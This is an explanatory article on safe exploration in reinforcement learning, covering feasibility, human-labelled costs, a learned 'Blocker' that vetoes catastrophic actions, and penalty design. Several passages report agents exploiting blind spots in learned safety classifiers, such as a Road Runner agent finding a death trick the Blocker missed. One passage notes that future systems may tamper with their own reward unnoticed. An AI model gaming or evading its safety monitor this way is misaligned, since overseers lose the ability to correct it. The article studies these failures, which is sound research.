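# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: keeping learned behaviour out of regions that humans have marked as undesirable

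## What does it mean for a learning agent to explore safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have used it to train robots, game players, cooling systems for data centres and, more recently, language models. Outside video games, some of the agent's errors do real damage. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to let an agent learn by trial and error while avoiding situations and behaviour that people have marked as undesirable.

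### States, rewards and policies

At every step the agent is in some *state*, its situation as far as the task is concerned, and chooses an *action*. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a *discount factor* slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy in its environment.

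The running example is a robot on a floor of square cells. It earns 20 on reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step. Two routes lead from the start to the goal. The short route takes 4 steps, 2 of them in cells that people have marked as undesirable. The detour takes 10 steps and avoids the marked cells. The robot can stop and turn round in any cell. Without discounting, the short route returns 20 − 4 = 16 and the detour 20 − 10 = 10. The reward does not depend on the marks, so by reward alone the short route is better by 6 points.

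Many current algorithms improve the policy with a *policy gradient*. The agent collects rollouts, works out which actions did better than usual, and makes those actions a little more probable and the others a little less. "Better than usual" has an exact meaning, the *advantage*. In the notation of *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) it is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s when the policy picks the action itself. The update follows this direction:

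∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here θ is the policy's parameters, J(θ) is its expected return, π(a | s; θ) is the probability it gives to action a in state s, and E is an average over rollouts. ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The formula also holds with Q in place of A, but subtracting V from Q reduces the variance of the estimate, which is the reason *Sampling Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning through Preference-Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2022) gives for doing it.

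Suppose the robot has found both routes and takes each half the time. Its expected return at the start is 13, so setting out on the short route has an advantage of +3 and setting out on the detour has an advantage of −3. Each update makes the robot more likely to take the short route through the marked cells.

The average in the formula is taken over rollouts of the current policy, which makes this *on-policy* learning. *Off-policy* learning also uses older rollouts or data from elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the usual comparison that on-policy methods are more stable but discard past experience, while off-policy methods get more out of each sample but risk instability. The difference also affects safety, because a purely on-policy learner has to crash to learn about crashes, while an off-policy learner can reuse the record of one crash many times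 or learn from another system's crash.

### Why an agent has to try things

At the start of training, the robot has no information about either route. If it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would stick with the first one that worked. To find a better one, it must sometimes take actions whose value it cannot yet estimate, which is called *exploration*.

The simplest way to explore is to add randomness. An agent that follows the *epsilon-greedy* rule takes its best-known action most of the time and, with a small probability epsilon, a random one. Robots with continuous motor commands add random noise to each command. This is a slow way to find anything far away. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the robot picks one of four directions at random at every step,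 it follows the marked 4-step route without a wrong turn once in 256 attempts and the 10-step detour about once in a million, so it completes the marked route about 4,000 times as often.

On real robots, random exploration is itself a hazard. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists what goes wrong: repeated falls, collisions of the robot with itself and with obstacles, and jerky motion that can damage the gearbox and actuators. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) write that drawing new noise at each step often works very well in simulation but makes real robots shake, which leads to poor exploration or even damage.

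The obvious remedy is coherent exploration, in which the agent keeps up one unusual course for many steps, but this can take it much further from where it started. In a small experiment in *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with nothing but noise, for 100 runs of 50 steps per type of noise. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with *white* noise, where each step's disturbance is independent of the last, and 61.4 cm with *red* noise, where each disturbance resembles the one before. Red noise was gentler on the gearbox, reducing jerk from 2.35 to 0.12, but López and Cruz note that correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. They still recommend schedules that fade towards red noise as the default for off-policy robot learning. However, they base their comparison on learning speed, final success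 and smoothness, and a smoothness measure would not penalise an arm for swinging smoothly into a bystander.

### The problem as stated in 2016

Safe exploration was already a research topic when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) included it among five practical problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. The paper groups the problems by where the design goes wrong. Some arise because the designer specifies the wrong objective, while safe exploration is in a group where the objective is right but the learning process causes harm. In the paper's example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

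Amodei and colleagues define the aim as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This allows some harm if exploring is valuable enough. In an Atari game the agent can only lose score, but in the real world a badly chosen action can destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. Common exploration methods do nothing to avoid such actions. Epsilon-greedy chooses exploratory actions at random, and R-max treats unexplored actions optimistically. Amodei and colleagues also warned that coherent exploration could be worse than random exploration, because consistently following a bad plan can be more insidious than making random moves.

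They were fairly hopeful that agents could do better with little knowledge. A person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge of tigers to see which is safer. Engineers in 2016 mostly got by with hard-coded rules, such as a helicopter controller that overrides the learned policy near the ground and gains altitude. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could write the full list. They described several other routes:

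- optimising for bad cases instead of the average
- learning from demonstrations
- exploring in simulation
- exploring freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm
- letting a trusted policy rule out actions it could not recover from
- asking a human

The running example doesn't fit neatly into the 2016 classification. The robot's reward leaves out the marks, which is a wrong objective under that scheme. Once people add the marks, the objective is right, but an exploration problem remains. The robot has to learn where the marked cells are and how to get around them, preferably without entering them each time it needs to learn something.

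### Marked, infeasible, trapped

The *marked region* is the set of states, actions or stretches of behaviour that humans have labelled undesirable. To stay out of it, an agent has to do more than check whether its next step is marked.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The marked region is collision. A car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2 × 10) to stop, which is about 25 metres at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). If the car is 15 metres from the obstacle at that speed, it has not yet collided, but it will hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h even if it brakes as hard as it can. The car is in an *infeasible state*, meaning that no policy can keep it out of the marked region.

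The *feasible set* contains the states from which some policy can stay out of the undesirable region permanently. Here it consists of every combination of speed and distance at which the car still has room to stop. Speed matters as well as distance, so a car at the same 15 metres but doing 50 km/h is in the set, because it needs less than 10 metres to stop.

A *trap* is a set of states that an agent cannot leave, whatever actions it takes. A wrecked car is in a trap. A car that has drifted onto a grass verge marked as undesirable is not in a trap, because it can steer back. A car that has rolled into a steep pit may be in a trap that nobody marked.

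Humans can usually say what a crash is, but working out which states make one unavoidable requires knowledge of how the car moves, which the agent often lacks. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call this the non-trivial part. Their example is a car on a slope too steep for its engine, which has not crashed yet but will under any control sequence. They also warn that the literature uses "safe state" inconsistently. Some authors mean any state outside the marked region, while others mean only a state in the feasible set. The car on the slope is safe only in the first sense. Infeasible states outside the marked region are called "irrecoverable" in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) and "unviable" in Eisele and colleagues' work.

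*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps. A perfect planner that looks at least that far ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as marked ones. The assumption suits the car, which crashes less than a second after its state becomes irrecoverable, but it is much less realistic for harms that build up slowly.

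A state is feasible if *some* policy can stay out of the marked region from there, but the policy being trained may not be able to. In one of Yang and colleagues' demonstrations, a braking policy trained for 50 steps ended in a violation, but after 10,000 steps it avoided one. The set of states from which a policy can stay out typically starts small and grows during training. The grid robot mostly avoids this problem because it can stop anywhere, which makes every unmarked cell feasible.

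### Three goals that are easy to confuse

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of the field as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment." A method can meet one of these two goals without the other. The goal during training is to have few *training violations*, meaning visits to the marked region while the agent is still learning. The goal at deployment is a finished policy that stays out of that region. Avoiding irreversible harm is a third goal, and meeting either of the first two does not guarantee it.

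A driving experiment in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) shows how many violations can occur during training. A standard algorithm, DrQ-v2, learned a car-racing task in which grass counted as unsafe. It spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass before it reached its best average return. The finished policy still touched grass, because its training had maximised return and never penalised driving on grass. Agents that trained entirely inside a learned simulator had no violations during training, because all their mistakes happened in the simulator. This zero count doesn't measure how well their finished policies avoid grass.

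*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates which algorithms have a proof of safety during training and which have one only for the final policy. One of the most popular formulations is the constrained Markov decision process that limits expected *cost*, a signal separate from reward that is positive in the regions humans have marked as undesirable. For this formulation, the survey lists 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment. Twelve have neither guarantee, five have a guarantee only after convergence, and one has both.

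These goals can also conflict, because an agent has to explore more cautiously to commit fewer violations during training, and caution can keep it from discovering a better route, or even a safer one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an agent starts without a model of its environment, an action may look dangerous only because the agent has so little data on it, and the agent has to try the action more times to find out that it is safe. For example, a robot that avoids all unfamiliar cells will never find the detour if it begins in one.

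Whether harm is irreversible does not depend on how many times the agent enters an undesirable state. The grid robot can cross the marked cells a thousand times in training and keep learning, while a single crash may end a car's training. Wachi and colleagues point out that standard algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other. A trap, which the agent cannot leave, violates this assumption. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption and required the agent to guarantee that it can return to its initial safe state. This rule would stop the grid robot from rolling down an unmarked stairwell, but it would let the robot drive through the marked cells any number of times, because it can always return.

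## How do humans tell the agent which regions are undesirable?

Someone has to mark the undesirable cells on the grid robot's floor, and the learner needs those marks as a cost for each step. People can write the rule that produces this cost, or they can give something easier, such as a verdict on a recorded run, and have a program work out the costs from it.

### Costs written by hand and labels on single states

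A hand-written cost is a short piece of code. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) defines a violation as coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle on a simulated highway, or as moving a simulated robot arm's gripper into a sphere around a hazard. A learner can use such a rule directly, with a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

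A hand-written cost function does not penalise undesirable behaviour that the programmer leaves out. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out that a cost function for real driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. People disagree about what counts as risky, and the code would have to account for every nearby car and pedestrian, which would take a lot of computation in a realistic simulator.

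People who cannot write the rule may still recognise a violation. The most direct way to use this ability is to show a person single states, each with the action the agent took, and have them label each pair "safe" or "unsafe". A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that any given state-action pair is safe, and the cost is 1 wherever that probability is below one half. We call such a classifier a *learned marker* because it extends the human marks to states that nobody has labelled. Chirra and colleagues prefer yes-or-no labels to scores because people score less consistently.

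Labelling every state takes a long time. In an Atari experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person took 0.8 seconds on average to label each observation. At that pace, a rollout of 1,000 steps takes 13 minutes to label, and agents often train for millions of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) notes that many earlier methods either needed such dense labels or assumed that the cost had a simple mathematical form, such as a linear one.

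### A person who blocks actions as they happen

Labelling a state after the agent has reached it is too late to prevent that violation. Saunders and colleagues therefore put a person between the agent and the game it was playing. At every frame, the person saw the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. A log recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.

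A person supervised the agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker learned only from the log of those decisions, unlike an automatic shield, which engineers derive from a model of the environment. It blocked any action whose danger score was above a threshold. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many harmless actions, so the researchers' procedure was to start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

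The researchers had to choose what to count as a catastrophe in each game:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

The experiments in "Trial without Error" were designed around events that a person can avert at the last moment. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would have been a much harder test, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when the paddle enters a state where losing the point is unavoidable.

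Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

However, the researchers could not remove the Blocker, because an agent that had mastered Pong under its supervision still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. When they stopped the agent from learning any further, the rate fell to 0.003 per episode, and it fell to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. They attributed the continued attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that keeps learning loses something it learned earlier, in this case that the forbidden zone brings a penalty.

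Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The low ρ came from an untrained agent that attempted catastrophes all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to around 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So the safer the agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge they could fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

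### One label for a whole rollout

Judging a recording afterwards is less work. In Chirra and colleagues' method, an evaluator watches a rollout, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. A segment can be as long as the whole rollout, in which case the evaluator gives one label for perhaps a thousand steps. A program then has to work out which steps made the segment unsafe, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

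In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. Over 1,000 steps, though, even a probability of 0.99 per step gives a product of about 0.00004, and training on products that collapse towards zero is unstable. Chirra and colleagues use a cruder rule, giving every step the label of its segment and training an ordinary classifier on the result. Unsafe steps occur only in unsafe segments, so their labels are always right. Safe steps occur in both kinds of segment and get conflicting labels. The best possible estimate under this rule is

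p(s, a) = g(s, a) / (g(s, a) + b(s, a))

where g and b measure how often action a in state s occurs in segments labelled safe and unsafe. The cost is 1 where p is below one half.

Suppose the grid robot has recorded 100 rollouts, 70 through the marked cells and 30 along the detour, and both routes begin with the same step. The steps through marked cells occur only in unsafe rollouts, so their p is 0 and they correctly receive a cost. The shared first step is harmless, but only 30 of the 100 rollouts containing it are safe, so its p is 0.3 and it also receives a cost. This false alarm disappears only if the data contains more safe rollouts than unsafe ones, or if people label shorter segments.

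If the labels are correct and cover every state, the inferred cost can be too high but never too low. A policy that stays within its budget on the inferred cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost, though it may be needlessly cautious. The proof does not cover states that appear in no labelled segment.

To decide which rollouts to show, the program groups similar states and counts how often each group has appeared in earlier feedback. A state is *novel* if its group has a count of zero, and the evaluator sees a rollout only if it contains at least a set number of novel states. Queries become rarer as the policy changes less. In a comparison over three training runs, this rule led to about 1,950 queries and gave better results than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000.

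Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 benchmark tasks, using a script instead of a human evaluator. In seven tasks the script gave one label per episode. In one of these, Point Circle, the finished policies violated the constraint on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run of a learner that knew the true cost. Two other methods that inferred safety from feedback averaged 11.4% and 35.2%.

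In the other four benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, the script labelled each state individually. The benchmark obstacles were so small that the agent touched them only briefly, and an untrained driving policy was so unsafe that every longer segment would have been labelled unsafe. Labelling whole rollouts therefore requires some safe rollouts early on, which are hard to get in the tasks where the agent starts out most dangerous.

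Chirra and colleagues' learner must still be given the budget, meaning how much cost is acceptable. Low and Kumar (2025) remove this requirement in *TRACES*. In their method, TraCeS, a rollout is labelled "safe" if its total cost stays within a budget that the learner is not given. After every step, a network estimates the probability that the rollout so far is safe, and the step's score is the new estimate divided by the previous one. If the estimate stays at 0.90, the step scores 1. If it drops from 0.90 to 0.45, the step scores 0.5. The product of the scores is the estimate for the whole rollout, and the network is trained to make this estimate match the label.

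Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the negative logarithm of a step's score can serve as that step's cost. A score of 1 gives a cost of 0, and a score of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69. An existing constrained learning algorithm then keeps the expected total cost below −log 0.9, or about 0.105, to hold the estimated share of safe rollouts at 90% or more. The network also keeps a running summary of the rollout, because a violation that is harmless as the first may exceed the budget as the 26th.

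The true budget in Low and Kumar's experiments was 25 violations, and a script again provided the labels. The inferred cost was typically highest in the five steps after a rollout went over 25, so TraCeS mostly found the step that changed the label. It also reacted to other violations, though less strongly. Low and Kumar report safe policies on all 12 tasks, but these results are averages over training runs. On Walker2d, the mean cost was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 across eight runs, so some runs probably went over 25. TraCeS needed fewer labelled rollouts than Chirra and colleagues' method on six of the eight tasks in the main comparison, for example 5,735 instead of 15,227 on Walker2d.

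People can also say which of two rollouts they prefer. Programs usually turn these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one rollout depends on the difference between the two scores. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, this model underestimates risk because safety costs are skewed by a few extremely large values.

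### A stop signal at the first violation

The least demanding task for a supervisor is to press stop when something goes wrong. In Gelo and colleagues' setting, each rollout either ends at its first violation and gets the label 1, or runs to completion and gets the label 0. The simplest cost function assigns 1 to the step where the supervisor stopped the run and 0 to every other step. In a highway driving task, a learner trained on this cost predicted almost no future cost even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle.

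Gelo and colleagues spread the cost over the earlier steps. They train a network to predict the final label from the steps so far, and the cost of each step is the amount by which it raises the prediction. The last step also receives the difference between the label and the last prediction, so the costs add up to the label. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 and the supervisor then stops the run, giving it a label of 1, the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The jump at the third step might be when the car can no longer brake in time. In a near miss that ends safely, the prediction rises and falls again, so the positive and negative costs cancel out.

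Each rollout's total cost stays the same, so each policy's expected cost does too, and the same policies meet the budget. Gelo and colleagues prove this for any prediction network, even an inaccurate one, but the proof applies to undiscounted costs. With a discount factor below 1, a cost counts for more when it moves to an earlier step, so the equality is no longer exact.

For each of the two tasks, Gelo and colleagues trained on 5,000 recorded episodes without any new interaction, and a script issued the stop signals. Violations fell roughly fivefold. In the highway task, the loss of return was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but with only five training runs a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. The method was also more robust than its competitors when the researchers moved the stop signals by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the labels. Gelo and colleagues caution that their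 costs reflect correlation, so the costs identify risky situations but not necessarily the actions that caused the harm.

### Labelling danger before the agent visits it

In most of these methods the agent has to enter the marked region before anyone can label it, and even with live blocking it has to make the attempt. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people label imagined behaviour instead. Their method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", and it works as follows:

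1. The agent collects rollouts, for example by acting at random. A program uses them to train a model of the environment, which predicts where rollouts start and which state follows each action.
2. The program composes a hypothetical rollout τ by maximising J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how useful a label would be, p is the plausibility of the rollout under the model, and λ sets how much plausibility matters.
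3. A person labels every step of this rollout as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program trains several classifiers on the labels and turns their average verdict into a reward, for example 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the classifiers have learned. Only then does the agent act, using the model and the learned reward to plan.

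The program uses four versions of J. The first looks for behaviour on which the classifiers disagree, and the second for behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The third looks for the highest predicted reward, which reveals states that the classifiers wrongly rate as good. The fourth looks for the lowest predicted reward, so that the person can confirm what is unsafe. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt results the most, because off-road states are rare in the data unless a program searches for them.

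In the clearest test of safe exploration, the agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right for the final test, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without the agent visiting any of them, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only on rollouts that the agent had carried out. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of test runs.

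The experiment's conditions strongly favoured ReQueST. A program simulated the person, and the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the square, including points the agent could not reach in one step. Reddy and colleagues call this experiment a sanity check and did not expect the method to succeed if queries were limited to movements the agent could make. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. In the general method, random exploration in step 1 can also enter the marked region, which moves the risk to an earlier stage unless the data come from a safe source.

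Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the random exploration and the simulated person with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, seeing only what was in front of it. In one version the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a network trained on their recordings learned to generate video of what would follow each action. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback on clips generated by the network. They drew a curve between −1 and 1 over the length of each clip instead of choosing labels, and the curve went negative when the agent was near the edge.

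Training with ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard algorithm. All the falls were contractors' own mistakes during exploration, and Rahtz and colleagues had made little effort to prevent them. When they removed the recordings of these falls and repeated the training, the finished agent was about as safe, so it could learn to avoid the edge without data from a real fall. The agent trained with the standard algorithm fell more than 900 times even in its best case before it learned not to, but it ended up collecting all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

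In the second version, the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined the standard agent's reward. Touching them was a violation. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely collected any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, but it needed detailed feedback in both versions. It performed poorly with simple good, neutral and unsafe labels because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined rollouts showed the agent eating an apple, which gave the classifiers too few examples to learn from.

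The method needs people who can explore safely, which is plausible for an arena but much less so for helicopter aerobatics. It also works best when danger has visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between a safe cup and a broken one.

### Errors of the learned marker

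A model that learns from human labels which regions are undesirable is least reliable where it has no labels. Even a small error rate can lead to many violations, because the model's errors are not spread evenly and training moves the policy towards regions that bring high reward and that the model rates as safe.

Suppose the grid robot has a larger floor, with 100 short routes to the goal. Each route passes through two marked cells that no other route uses, so there are 200 marked cells in total. A learned marker detects 198 of them and misses two on the same route, so its *false-negative rate* is 1%. The learner subtracts 10 from the return for each marked cell the marker detects.

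| Route | Return before cost | Cost the learner sees | Return the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 short routes with recognised cells | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Short route with the missed cells | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the robot tries the short routes equally often, and the marker misses one violation in 100. As training continues, the policy shifts to the route with the highest visible return, which is the one whose violations the marker misses. Eventually the robot takes this route on every run and enters two marked cells each time. The marker's false-negative rate is still 1% over the whole floor, but it is 100% on the cells the robot now visits.

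In Road Runner, agents can profit from dying, because a death at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the corner looks different from the rest of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. In Saunders and colleagues' procedure, the Blocker takes over from the human when it does well on held-out labels, but these come from the same early hours of play and contain little about places that the agent reaches much later.

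The researchers then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This was a large improvement for so little work, but it still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

Relabelling can correct mistakes in the old data or add labels from places that the policy has only recently reached. On the grid robot's floor, a person who reviews a few current rollouts will see both missed cells at once. The two new labels lower the return of that route to −4, and the robot goes back to the detour. Thousands of extra labels from elsewhere on the floor might not have helped. But relabelling does not undo violations from before the review, and if undesirable cells on a second route were also left unmarked, the robot could move there next.

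New labels are therefore needed as the policy changes. Low and Kumar retrain their network during learning on a mix of new and old rollouts to prevent forgetting. Chirra and colleagues' novelty rule sends a rollout to the evaluator when it reaches unfamiliar states, but by then the agent has already visited them. ReQueST's highest-reward queries are designed to expose the marker's errors before the agent acts. On the square with the trap, the first of these queries pointed to the upper right corner, because the classifiers had wrongly learned from early demonstrations that moving further up and to the right was always good. The simulated user labelled the corner as neutral, which corrected the error without risk. This method can only find errors in situations that the environment model can represent.

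All these repairs depend on a labeller who recognises the problem. In the experiments by Chirra, Low, Gelo and Reddy and their colleagues, scripts with access to the true cost provided the labels, so those results provide little evidence about human error beyond the artificial noise that Gelo and colleagues added. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own reward in ways people cannot recognise. People would then label the tampering as safe, and asking them for more labels would not correct the marker.

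## How do penalties and constraints steer learning away from an undesirable region?

Once a hand-written rule or a learned marker assigns a cost to each step, training has to balance that cost against the reward. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every marked step. Constrained methods instead set a limit on the total cost and determine the penalty during training.

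### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the grid robot loses *p* points for every marked step. The short route has two marked steps, so it returns 16 − 2*p*, while the detour still returns 10. The detour is better only if *p* is greater than 3. With *p* = 2, the short route returns 12, which is still more than the detour, even though the robot loses 4 points on every run.

The threshold of 3 depends on the floor's layout, not on how bad the marked cells are. If the detour took 30 steps, it would return −10, and the penalty would have to exceed 13. So whoever picks p needs to know how much reward the forbidden shortcut offers, which is hard to estimate before an agent has learned the task.

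A penalty just above the threshold ranks the routes correctly but gives a weak learning signal. With p = 3.5, the short route returns 9, so a robot that takes each route half the time sees an advantage of −0.5 for the short route and +0.5 for the other. With p = 10, the advantages are −7 and +7. This stronger signal can tempt designers to choose a very large penalty.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that is always large enough. They consider tasks without discounting in which every run ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their *Minmax penalty* is the reward the agent should get for entering an unsafe state:

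R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, taken over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. C is the *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, find the state from which their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. (The definition has to leave out pairs that are equally safe, because otherwise C would be zero in almost any task.)

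The product (R_max − R_min) · D is a generous estimate of how much more reward an unsafe policy could gain than a safe one. In a deterministic environment, C is 1 and a penalty of that size cancels the gain. If actions are unreliable, the safer policy may reduce the chance of a bad ending by only a few percentage points, so the penalty has to be larger to outweigh the same gain. In a four-state example from the paper, C falls to 0.2 when the randomness parameter is 0.4, and the penalty has to be five times (R_max − R_min) · D.

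Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty harsher than R̄, the optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Their claim that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe is too strong. Suppose that entering a marked cell ended the grid robot's run, and that no run could last more than 10 steps. Rewards per step range from −1 to 19, so the formula gives a penalty of −200. But the robot could reach the goal only by the detour, because entering a marked cell would end the run, so it would avoid those cells even with no penalty. The formula gives a penalty that is large enough for the worst case but often far larger than the task needs.

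Calculating C and D would require knowing every policy, so the practical version estimates the penalty during training. It records the lowest and highest values the agent has predicted so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the agent learns how much reward it can gain or lose. On a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the actions were random, the agent kept falling in under small fixed penalties and learned more slowly under large ones, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, a standard algorithm and two constrained algorithms with a budget of zero all kept colliding fairly often. The learned penalty sharply reduced collisions over 10 training runs, but it also lowered the return.

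The agent must enter unsafe states before it can learn from the penalty, so this method does not prevent violations during training. The theory also covers only unsafe states that end the run, so it does not address the grid robot, which can drive through the marked cells and out the other side.

### When the penalty is too large

A very large penalty can stop an agent from learning the task. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and 1,000 points for entering a marked cell. Until it finds the goal, the best policy it has learned is to stand still, which loses only 100 points over 100 steps, but it can't find the goal without moving.

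Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed an agent become too cautious to keep exploring in Island Navigation, a grid world where entering water brings a penalty and ends the episode. Each episode used one of four layouts, chosen at random. The agent explored at first, but later only moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. It had come to assign low value to every cell, even those well away from the water. Mani and colleagues attribute this to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on what a network learns later. An agent that stops exploring no longer collects the evidence that would correct its estimates. With policy gradients, the learning signal for actions it almost never takes also shrinks towards zero.

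When the agent received one more input, the distance to the nearest water cell, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and reached the goal. The penalty was the same, but the agent could now associate it with the right states.

Real tasks do not provide such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. After each episode, a program labels every visited state with the number of steps until the next violation, or with a maximum value if none followed. The network learns to predict a probability for each number of steps, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input. The training data come from many past versions of the policy, so the network also learns about states that the current policy no longer visits.

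Adding the network to Constrained Policy Optimization, one of several constrained algorithms tested, reduced the number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen while learning to turn it from 6,667 to 4,797, and raised its return from 4,154 to 7,176. With that many drops, the hand was still not exploring safely in any ordinary sense. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% and the total cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997. These figures are averages over five training runs and vary widely (the 47% has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points), but both return and safety improved in all four tasks.

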